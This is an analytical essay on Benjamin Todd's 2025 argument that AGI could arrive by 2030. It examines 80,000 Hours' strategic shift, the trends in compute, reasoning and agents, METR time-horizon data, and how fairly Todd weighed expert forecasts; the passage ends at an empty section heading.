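# Benjamin Todd's 2025 turn to short AGI timelines

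## What did Todd and 80,000 Hours prioritise before 2025, and what changed?

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation named after the number of hours in an average career. It gives free research and support to people who want careers tackling the world's most pressing problems, according to its *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*. Its values draw on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In spring 2025 Todd published two essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which he treated its arrival before 2030 as a serious possibility.

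An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a probability by a date, such as a 25% chance by 2030. Forecasters who agree about the pace of progress can still give very different dates if they choose different levels. Todd defines AGI as "a system capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans" in the current version of the main essay, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. The forecasting site Metaculus's definition includes general robotic abilities but no test of long projects. Todd points out in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* that an AI could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

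### How 80,000 Hours compares problems

80,000 Hours has long compared problems on three factors. Scale is how much good would follow from solving the problem. Neglectedness is how few people, and how little money, already go to it. Solvability is how far extra effort would move it. With matching units, the factors multiply to give the good that one more person can do:

good per extra person = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more workers) × (% more workers per extra person)

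An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. Suppose that fully solving either of two problems, one crowded and one neglected, would do 1,000 units of good. The crowded problem has 10,000 people working on it, and doubling that number would solve 10% of it. The neglected problem is harder and has only 100 people working on it, and doubling that number would solve 2% of it. One more person on the crowded problem adds 0.01% to its workforce, solves about 0.001% of the problem and does 0.01 units of good. One more person on the neglected problem adds 1%, solves about 0.02% and does 0.2 units, twenty times as much.

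In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours still gave the size of the risks and the limited amount of existing work as its reasons for prioritising AI.

### AI before 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and had offered some research and support on the subject before that. Todd had been writing about AGI since 2014, when its arrival within five years "seemed very unlikely", according to the 2025 text of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

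Todd did not make AI his own main work in those years. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described 2015 or 2016 as the moment for a "mini call to action". OpenAI had just started, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was recent, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Todd advised others that it was a good time to work on AI but kept building the effective altruism movement himself. He thought that work suited his skills better and that AI was still very uncertain. He also thought a community committed to doing good in general could move to whichever problem later turned out to be most pressing. He now says he "almost" wishes he had followed his own advice, since many who followed it now hold senior posts in the field.

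So "turn" is only partly accurate. The estimate of how soon AGI might come changed, but AI stayed at the top of the list in 2025, and 80,000 Hours said that its values had not changed. It wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Todd's recollection of 2014 suggests a similar shift, but he gives no number, so the size of his own shift is hard to measure.

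The share of work that went to AI also grew, but gradually. Todd said in 2026 that he had been working directly on AI for "the last few years", so his own shift began before the essays. Asked what had convinced him, he pointed to the mechanics of scaling rather than any single event, explaining that better models bring in revenue that pays for more computer chips, which in turn produce better models. He said that as timelines shortened, the case for working directly on AI grew stronger relative to building a movement, which helps indirectly.

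### The posts of 2024 and 2025

Todd's Substack newsletter shows the same gradual build-up. On 21 December 2024 he wrote about funding opportunities in AI safety. The next day he published "How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?", which opens by supposing that AGI arrives within a couple of years. On 12 January 2025 he wrote about how quickly robots could scale up. In February he criticised the AI sceptic Gary Marcus for judging the technology by outdated models, and then called training AI to reason the year's most important story. On 20 March he described the graph of time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as the most important in AI. Two days later he published a summary of a new guide to careers that help AGI go well.

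The two essays belong to this run of posts, but their dates and titles are easy to confuse because each was published in two places and later retitled.

| Subject | On the 80,000 Hours site | On Substack |
|---|---|---|
| Review of expert forecasts | 21 March 2025, "When do experts expect AGI to arrive?" | 9 April 2025, "Shortening AGI timelines" |
| Main argument | March or 5 April 2025, "The case for AGI by 2030" | 6 April 2025, "The case for AGI by 2030" |

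Todd's review, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), is dated March in its bibliographic record and now appears on the 80,000 Hours site as "Shrinking AGI timelines". His main argument, *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), was first published in March 2025 according to the organisation's page, but on 5 April according to its bibliographic record. The page is now titled "Will we have AGI by 2030?" and was revised in October 2026. The guide's summary also had two names. In an audio version from 31 March, titled *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* (2025), Todd described the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 as "high enough to act on".

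Todd explained why he led with timelines in replies to comments on the forum copy of *The case for AGI by 2030*. The essay was the first chapter of a guide for new audiences, and he wrote that, in his experience, nothing was more likely to make people take AI risk seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. He accepted that this message could also draw people into building AGI, but expected the guide to add proportionally more to the pool of safety talent. The essay was therefore partly meant to recruit people, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a reason to check its evidence carefully. In the audio version, Todd said that AGI by 2030 was definitely not guaranteed, though one could make "a surprisingly good argument for it".

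The career posts came after the forecasts. "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" appeared on 29 April. "How not to lose your job to AI", published on 24 June, is about the reader's own livelihood and the skills that AI will make more valuable. Todd discussed personal preparation again that August in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), a podcast episode that covers saving, resilience and citizenship as well as skills.

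### How a shorter timeline changes career advice

80,000 Hours argued that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled. Work that produces results after that does much less for this particular problem.

People usually spend years building skills, credentials and contacts, which 80,000 Hours calls career capital, before they have much influence. Someone who began ten years of preparation in 2025 would have ten years to use it if AGI arrived in 2045, but would finish five years too late if AGI arrived in 2030. A shorter timeline therefore lowers the value of long training and raises the value of jobs that a person can start soon. 80,000 Hours suggested that people in any field consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons".

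Neglectedness supports the same conclusion. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its risks and governments will have had less time to prepare, so each person already in the field makes a bigger difference.

A person's ability to help also grows over time, which weighs against both of these. In the 2026 interview, Todd compares a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years rising through government. The official may be able to do ten or even a hundred times as much. A student who drops everything to prepare for the earliest possible AGI date gives up that growth and may still achieve little in time.

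### The organisation's own shift

80,000 Hours made a similar decision. On 20 March 2025, the day before Todd's review of expert forecasts appeared, its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Bowerman promised a fuller argument in an upcoming AGI career guide, which Todd was writing, but did not credit the decision to him. As evidence for short timelines, Bowerman cited Metaculus forecasts, an analysis of the limits to scaling, the views of company insiders and a report by the research group Convergence Analysis.

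The change varied by programme. The advisers already prioritised people interested in AI risk. The job board would keep listing other roles but set a higher bar for them. New articles unrelated to AGI would more or less stop, because each one takes staff time that could go to one about AGI. The podcast changed most visibly. In comments under the announcement, 80,000 Hours staff (2025) wrote that about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI, and that they tentatively expected the share to reach about 80% over the next two years.

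Many of those who replied were unhappy about the loss of breadth. One commenter, who worked on AI full time, argued that the leading cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to focus entirely on it. They cited a survey in which about 30% of self-identified effective altruists said they would not have joined a movement that left out their top cause. Another commenter wanted the AI work under a separate name so that the original multi-cause advice service could continue. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected the group there to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice.

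Staff answered that the older material would stay online, and that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons still counted where it would help AI go better. They had considered a second website and had not ruled it out, but they did not think they had time to set up a new organisation. They also thought the existing site did not convey how urgent they believed the problem was. Some readers preferred the new candour to an appearance of openness, which is a reasonable defence of the announcement but does not help a student who wants advice about global health. Bowerman conceded that he should have done more to soften the news.

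One reader asked whether the organisation's reputation would suffer for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. A staff member agreed that it might. The organisation planned to state its uncertainty openly and to tell people that a career plan which depends on fast progress is a bet. The staff member added that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact "but better for the world". In June, 80,000 Hours (2025) followed up with a newsletter on the reasons to expect a longer path, which told subscribers there was a good chance AGI would not arrive by 2030.

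The plan is weaker on when to change course. 80,000 Hours set itself "a reasonably high threshold" for doing so and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. It mentioned new information about the trajectory of AI, or about its own impact, but named no observation, date or measure that would count as such a sign. Staff later added that they would check whether developments matched their expectations, and the announcement promised a review of priorities after 2025. Without a specific threshold set in advance, an outsider cannot tell a delay that the organisation expected from one that should have prompted a change of strategy.

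### Planning for three scenarios

Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026. Its top recommendations are working to prevent humans from losing control of AI systems and working to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Todd told an interviewer that his own views on causes take up a fairly small part of the book, and that most of it offers methods readers can use whatever problem they care about.

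For planning, he finds it useful to think in three scenarios:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, cites the estimate of Anthropic's Jack Clark that there is a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.
- Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
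- The current approach runs out of room, scaling becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

The reader then asks how likely each scenario is, how much more an extra person matters in it, and how much they could do by then. Multiplying the answers gives a rough comparison. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fast scenario has a 30% chance and the middle one 40%, and that an extra person matters twice as much in the fast one (4 against 2). A student whose ability would grow from 1 to 10 between the two dates scores 1.2 for the fast scenario and 8 for the middle one, so they should plan for the middle one. An established official whose ability would grow only from 10 to 12 scores 12 and 9.6, so they should plan for the fast one.

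Todd says that the best year to aim for is where the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage. Ability multiplied by leverage actually peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is falling, which may not be where the curves cross, but the practical advice is much the same. Most people should aim somewhat later than the shortest scenario, and those with little career capital later still. Todd also recommends more urgency than he would have ten years ago, and thinks that people can often move into the field within months, including through operations, communications and policy jobs that need no background in AI. He advises against acting as if it were "three years or nothing".

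## Why did Todd think AGI by 2030 was plausible?

In the spring 2025 version of his main essay, Todd identified four trends that had been making AI more capable and argued that all four would probably continue until at least 2028. He thought the resulting systems might be able to speed up AI research itself. AI company leaders were then predicting AGI within about two to five years. Todd thought they were probably a bit too optimistic, but that there was enough evidence to take them seriously. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that matches human performance at almost all knowledge work, which is a lower bar than the "better than humans" in the current version of the essay.

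### Larger pretraining runs

In pretraining, a developer feeds data, mostly internet text, through a neural network, which uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters to predict missing words. The training program compares each prediction with the real words and adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions more accurate. It repeats this for trillions of pieces of data.

With more compute, developers can train models with more parameters on more data. Todd wrote that each tenfold increase in training compute had steadily improved performance across many tests. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law and had published papers about it by 2020, so GPT-4 did not surprise people who followed that work.

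The compute used to train the largest models was growing by more than four times a year. Spending rose 2.5 times a year, chips became 1.3 times faster, and a better fit between chips and AI work added another 1.3 times. Developers were also finding more efficient algorithms. Todd estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute:

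4 (compute) × 3 (efficiency) = 12 times a year

At these rates, compute grows about 1,000-fold in five years and efficiency about 240-fold, for a combined gain of roughly 250,000-fold. A 300,000-fold gain takes about 5.1 years. Todd gave 300,000 as the gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, but that step took only about four years, so effective compute must have grown about 23-fold a year. The mismatch has little effect on his projection, which uses the slower rate. Growing twelvefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, effective compute would gain another factor of 300,000 by spring 2028. Todd expected someone to have trained a model that large, which he nicknamed GPT-6, by around then.

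Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected such a model to cost about $10 billion to train. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each making $50–100 billion a year in profit, so they could afford it. Todd thought training data was the resource most likely to run short, but he cited an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which suggested there would be enough.

The efficiency figure is less certain than the compute figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, close to Todd's figure, but the 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months allows for gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. With compute still growing fourfold a year,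 a 300,000-fold gain could take from about four years to more than six.

Later work also casts doubt on a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) traces 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little compute. Threefold a year may therefore be an average over a few large jumps, which would make it a poor predictor of progress over any particular five years.

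### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A model fresh from pretraining often produces bizarre text. Developers first dealt with this by asking people to rate a model's outputs and then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind that people preferred. The newer method, which Todd considered especially important, replaces the human rater with a problem that has a checkable answer:

1. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a maths puzzle.
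2. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer.
3. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely.
4. The process repeats with more problems.

Before 2023, using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason barely worked, because they made so many mistakes that there were seldom right answers to reinforce. By late 2024 it was working well. GPT-4 had scored only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people can't. OpenAI's o1, made by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, scored 70%, about level with the experts.

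Progress was more dramatic on FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI wrote to be far harder than existing maths benchmarks. Earlier models had solved at most about 2% of it. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its next reasoning model, o3, had solved 25%. Todd noted that OpenAI had been involved in creating the benchmark. In a May 2025 audio version of the essay, he added that the company had tested o3 with better scaffolding than the public version had. He still thought o3 was much better than earlier models, a conclusion that does not depend on the exact score.

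Todd saw plenty of room to scale up reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reproduced many of o1's results with a simple version of the method, spending perhaps $1 million on the reinforcement learning stage. Larger companies could spend a thousand times as much. The method also eased the data shortage, because a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The method depends on being able to check the answers. Todd expected the skills to carry over at least a little to areas such as business strategy, and said that how well they would carry over was a crucial question.

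### Test-time compute

The third driver is the compute that a model uses while it answers. A model that reasons unreliably gains little from extra time because its errors build up and it drifts off topic, but better reasoning makes long chains of thought useful. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute, and that o1 could produce about as much reasoning as a person could in an hour. When OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising.

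A system can also use extra compute to try a problem 1,000 times and choose the most common answer. Todd expected that a customer who paid 100,000 times the normal price could get results about two years sooner. Few people would pay that much for everyday questions, but $1 million could be cheap for an important engineering problem.

Developers can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat these steps with the new model. DeepMind used essentially this process to make its program AlphaZero superhuman at Go within days.

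### Agent scaffolding

An agent works towards a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. This requires software around the model, called scaffolding. The model makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser to carry out part of it, stores the results in memory and revises the plan. It continues until it reaches the goal or determines that it can't.

Todd used a simple calculation to show why a modest improvement in an agent's accuracy on each step might suddenly make it much better at whole tasks. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps and one failed step ruins the booking, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

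The calculation assumes that an agent can't recover from a mistake, but newer models were getting better at recovering. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined samples of failed attempts by an older GPT-4 model and by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 cases compared with 8 for GPT-4, but its failures came on harder tasks.

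Todd's evidence that agents were beginning to work came mainly from software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that mostly take about an hour, GPT-4 with simple scaffolding solved about 20% and o3 reportedly over 70%. He gave more weight to RE-Bench, a set of seven difficult AI research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Agents built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts made better use of extra time and were ahead at about four hours.

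Todd called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers. Good tests of it were scarce, and a few serious weaknesses could keep agents from being widely useful.

### The time horizon trend

RE-Bench gave a snapshot of what agents could do. To measure the trend, METR timed skilled people on software, cybersecurity and AI engineering tasks, gave the same tasks to models released since 2019, and calculated a time horizon for each model. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

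probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is how long a task takes skilled people, and *h* is the model's time horizon. β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take skilled people an hour.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for the best models in March 2025, doubling about every seven months. Todd wrote that it seemed to have doubled every four months since 2024, and later added that o3, which was tested after he published, was on this faster trend. Kwa and colleagues measured o3's horizon at 110 minutes, well above the long-run trend, but had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven models. Using models from 2024, they estimated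 a doubling time of 143 days, which is closer to five months than four.

The choice makes a large difference over the 45 months the table covers, from March 2025 to December 2028. The table starts from a one-hour horizon and counts 167 working hours as a month, as METR does.

| Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 | 86 hours (about two working weeks) | 17 hours (about two working days) |
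| 143 days | 9.6 | 765 hours (between four and five months) | 150 hours (just under a month) |
| 4 months | 11.3 | 2,400 hours (more than a working year) | 490 hours (about three months) |

Todd's essay projected that AI would be able to do tasks of "several weeks" by the end of 2028, which is slightly longer than the slower trend implies and far shorter than the faster one does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) kept the long-run doubling time at 196 days, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post about the update, gives 131 days for the period since 2023.

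The last column matters because an employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and the table uses five. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, as reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. Yet the 80% horizon was growing about as fast as the 50% one. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), agents on the seven-month trend will take 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on the same tasks. Requiring higher reliability therefore delays the forecast by a year or two, if the trend holds.

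### Why the years to 2030 mattered

Todd did not expect these trends to last long after 2028. He thought four inputs would become hard to increase:

- **Money.** Companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on computer clusters that could train a GPT-6-sized model. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, comparable to the Apollo programme.
- **Chips.** The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, could make five times as many by using capacity that then went mostly to mobile phones. Fifty times as many would require a huge programme of factory building.
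- **Electricity.** AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%.
- **Researchers.** Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs a growing workforce. OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and Todd expected the supply of talent to tighten in the early 2030s.

The shortages also reinforce each other, since researchers with less new compute can run fewer experiments. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours considered chips a bigger problem than money, because AI already used about half of the most advanced chip production capacity.

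If nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Todd therefore thought the yearly chance would rise until around 2027 and then decline, perhaps to a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s. Progress would slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI earned enough to pay for its next round of training or did enough research to make up for the shortage of people.

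Todd seems to have overstated how much AI progress would slow. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. By his figures, one generation of models is a gain of about 500-fold in effective compute, which takes two and a half years at 12-fold annual growth. If compute and efficiency each grow by 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), and a 500-fold gain takes just under eight years. It takes about 15 years only if the two together grow by 50% a year.

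The October 2026 revision no longer gives the 14-year figure. 80,000 Hours now writes that two years of progress might take five to seven years, which fits the 2.25 rate, at which it would take about six. Progress at a third of its former speed is still much slower, but it makes AGI in the 2030s more likely than the original figure implied.

### The objection Todd took most seriously

Todd also set out what he considered the best argument against his view. On this argument, AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks and keep beating benchmarks, but it might improve slowly or not at all at work that is long, messy and dependent on context, as much professional work is. Developers can't quickly check whether an AI has done such work well, which makes it hard to train with reinforcement learning, and the training data contains few examples of it.

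If such work makes up a large part of most jobs, AI's overall effect is limited. Todd's example is a software engineer who spends half the day coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the day's work still takes 55% as long as before, so the engineer becomes only 1.8 times as productive. Research might benefit even less, since having an original idea is a very poorly defined task. AI companies would then earn too little to justify training runs above $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028.

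Todd pointed mainly to the time horizon trend, because longer tasks require more planning and a better grasp of context. He added that an AI can divide a long task into short ones, and that the human brain proves such abilities are possible.

METR's data supports part of this answer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. But all the tasks were scored automatically, so even the messy ones were easier to check than much office work.

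Context is a bigger problem for Todd's answer. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon could therefore correspond to three to twelve minutes of work for an experienced employee. Dividing up a long task doesn't solve this either, because somebody has to choose the right parts, and errors multiply across them as in the hotel example. The trend was a good reason to expect agents to keep improving, but weaker evidence that they would soon do whole jobs.

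### How likely he thought it was

Todd simplified the future into two scenarios. In one, AI capable of "transformative effects" arrives by around 2030 and progress continues or accelerates. In the other, AI gets much better at well-defined tasks but cannot do long, messy work, and progress slows. He rated them roughly 50/50, though he said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

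The 50% is not an estimate for AGI as Todd defined it at the start of the essay. He said he was most interested in forecasting AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, and in a note he suggested setting the threshold at a research team with AI help being more than twice as productive as one without. He wrote that AI that can do almost all remote work more cheaply than a person "may well take longer", and gave no separate probability for it. He considered AGI basically here already if it meant only reasoning better than almost anyone who has an hour to think.

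He also called it "clearly overconfident" to put the probability of AGI before 2030 below 10%. Here he used AGI in the essay's general sense of AI at or above human level at most cognitive tasks, and he thought the evidence made AGI by 2030 a serious possibility whatever the exact definition. The essay therefore supports a probability of at least 10% for AI that could do most people's jobs, though probably less than the 50% he gave to transformative AI.

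## What did expert forecasts show, and did Todd use them fairly?

Todd's main essay argued from technical trends. In the companion review for 80,000 Hours, he looked for experts who could say when AGI would arrive and found only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". He compared five groups by the date by which each gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The last column below adds what the groups' forecasts imply for 2030.

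| Group | Date of forecast | What counts as AGI | 25% chance by | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | No figure |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2032 | 10–25% |
| Metaculus forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 2027 | 25–50% |
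| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Same four-part test | 2047 | About 1% |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2023 | Same four-part test | About 2029 | 28% |

The 1% comes from a separate question with a different test of AGI, so it is only a rough guide. It still matters because it is far below the 10% that Todd treated as the lowest reasonable estimate, a gap that a table of 25% dates doesn't show.

### Why Todd discounted each group

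Todd did not explain how he turned company leaders' predictions of AGI in two to five years into a 25% chance by 2026. He noted that people who run AI companies are bound to be optimistic about AI, gain from hype when they raise money, have no special skill in forecasting and had been too optimistic before. But they see the next generation of systems first, and he thought they had been among the most accurate about recent progress. He guessed that AGI would come later than they expected, "but maybe only by a few years".

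Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on near-term political and economic events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for a four-month contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the contest. Todd's figure comes from 33 superforecasters and is 2047 in his table but 2048 in his text. He gave it little weight because they made their forecasts before ChatGPT, knew little about AI and had already been wrong about the growth of training compute.

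Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with an especially strong record who had studied AI much more closely. Todd inferred their 2029 date from the 28% chance they gave of AGI by 2030. He worried that people unusually interested in AI are more likely to join such a team or to forecast on Metaculus. He also doubted that skill at predicting next year's politics carries over to predicting a radically new technology decades away.

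Samotsvety, Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters all used the same definition of AGI, but the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving differ by up to 20 years, so the definition can't explain the gap. Either the later groups had learned from ChatGPT or they attracted people who already expected AGI soon, and these forecasts alone don't show which.

### The Metaculus definition

To meet the Metaculus definition, a single system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries to expose it as a machine. As The Decoder explains, the system must also have expertise in many fields, pass difficult tests and have robotic skills, such as assembling an object from a demonstration or written instructions.

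Todd considered the Metaculus definition too loose, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. He also considered it too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, so a system that could do every remote job might still not meet it. These faults push the date in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so the Metaculus date may be too early or too late for the kind of AI Todd cared about.

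### The researchers' two answers

The largest group was the 2,778 researchers who answered a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. In his summary, Todd wrote "better or more cheaply", which is an easier test. For all occupations, the 50% date was 2116.

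An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so Todd could not see why the second date should be so much later. He suggested that respondents might be imagining a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as priest, even though AI is better at every task, or that they might not have considered the questions carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers an explanation similar to his first one. It treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition for the occupations question requires only that suitable machines "could be built", whether or not anyone uses them.

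According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, so the respondents were not contradicting themselves. Earlier rounds of the survey had produced the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that the wording changes how people think. "All tasks" may make people think of a list of separate skills, while "all occupations" may remind them of the hardest parts of real jobs.

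This makes the 2047 date as doubtful as the 2116 one, but Todd's table includes only the tasks question. He argued this question was more relevant to when AI might speed up research. The occupations forecast did not reach 10% until 2037, so a reader who saw both forecasts would have found researchers much more divided about 2030.

The survey's figures for AI research are closer to the pessimistic answer. Todd reported a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Since AI research is one of "all tasks", this is inconsistent with a 25% chance of AI doing everything by about 2032. He replied in a note that AI that meaningfully speeds up research would probably come before AI that replaces researchers. That is reasonable, but it means the survey has no direct forecast of the milestone he considered most important.

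The forecast years are also less precise than they look. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

Todd had better evidence for thinking that the researchers were too pessimistic. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably already do it when they were surveyed. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks also moved 13 years closer between the two surveys. Forecasts that change this much in a year aren't a reliable basis for either ruling out AGI by 2030 or expecting it.

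### What follows from the disagreement

Giving some weight to every group, Todd drew the modest conclusion that experts saw AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expected it to take much longer. He thought expert opinion could "neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". The five forecasts support that conclusion, and would support it equally well if the company leaders were excluded.

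Todd argued that disagreement among experts did not justify doing nothing. If 30% of experts say your airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, he reasoned, you should act as if there is a significant risk.

The analogy works as an argument for precaution, but the 30% is a share of experts, not the probability of an explosion. That probability may be well above 30% if the worried experts are usually right, or below 1% if they raise the alarm before every flight. A passenger who can easily take another plane should get off in either case, so the decision to get off is weak evidence of how dangerous the flight is.

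Changing careers is a much bigger sacrifice than changing flights, and Todd's own method for choosing between career plans requires a probability for each scenario. The analogy can persuade people to take AGI seriously, but they can't use it to decide whether to plan for 2030 or 2040.

### The dispute over company leaders

The main essay opened with statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom had recently become more confident. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a weak opening, saying that company heads have strong reasons to make AGI sound close, and compared them to tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. Todd answered that the question was about capabilities, not harm, and that it would be sensible to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. The commenter replied that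 car makers have a motive to exaggerate too.

Another commenter pointed out that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015, and suspected Amodei of a similar habit. In 2023 Amodei had said that something like a well-educated human might be two or three years away, and in early 2025 he was again talking about two or three years. Todd thought the two forecasts referred to different milestones, the first being a model that could pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation and the second a model that could do new scientific research. He accepted that Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

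A third objection was that OpenAI's own revenue projection, reportedly $100–120 billion in 2029, seemed low for a company about to build AGI. Todd replied that revenue would lag behind capabilities and that OpenAI might think investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. When a commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI was honest only when it predicted AGI, Todd said he didn't especially trust its statements "on either front".

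The most serious charge was that Todd played down experts who disagreed with him and played up those who agreed. One commenter asked why he quoted three chief executives at the start if he gave so little weight to the researchers' survey. Todd replied that the essay reported the companies' claims to examine the evidence for them, and that his argument didn't depend on their authority.

That is a good defence of the essay's logic. Todd then asks in the opening whether the leaders' confidence is "just hype", and his argument about the four drivers of progress would be the same without the quotations. But the defence doesn't answer the charge that he weighed the experts unevenly.

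The evidence for that charge is mixed. Todd listed four weaknesses for company leaders, the group that agreed with him most, and as many for the XPT superforecasters. He also had evidence of past errors by both the researchers and the superforecasters. But he moved the leaders' dates back by only "a few years", while he set aside the researchers' occupations forecast as probably careless. His reasoning was mostly fair, but his choice of numbers was less so. The main essay's opening made this worse by presenting new readers with three confident executives before any doubter.

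Todd told the commenters that companies were most worth listening to about specific capabilities in the next two or three years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. That supports his claim about near-term capabilities, but not the leaders' dates for AGI.

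### Forecasts since the review

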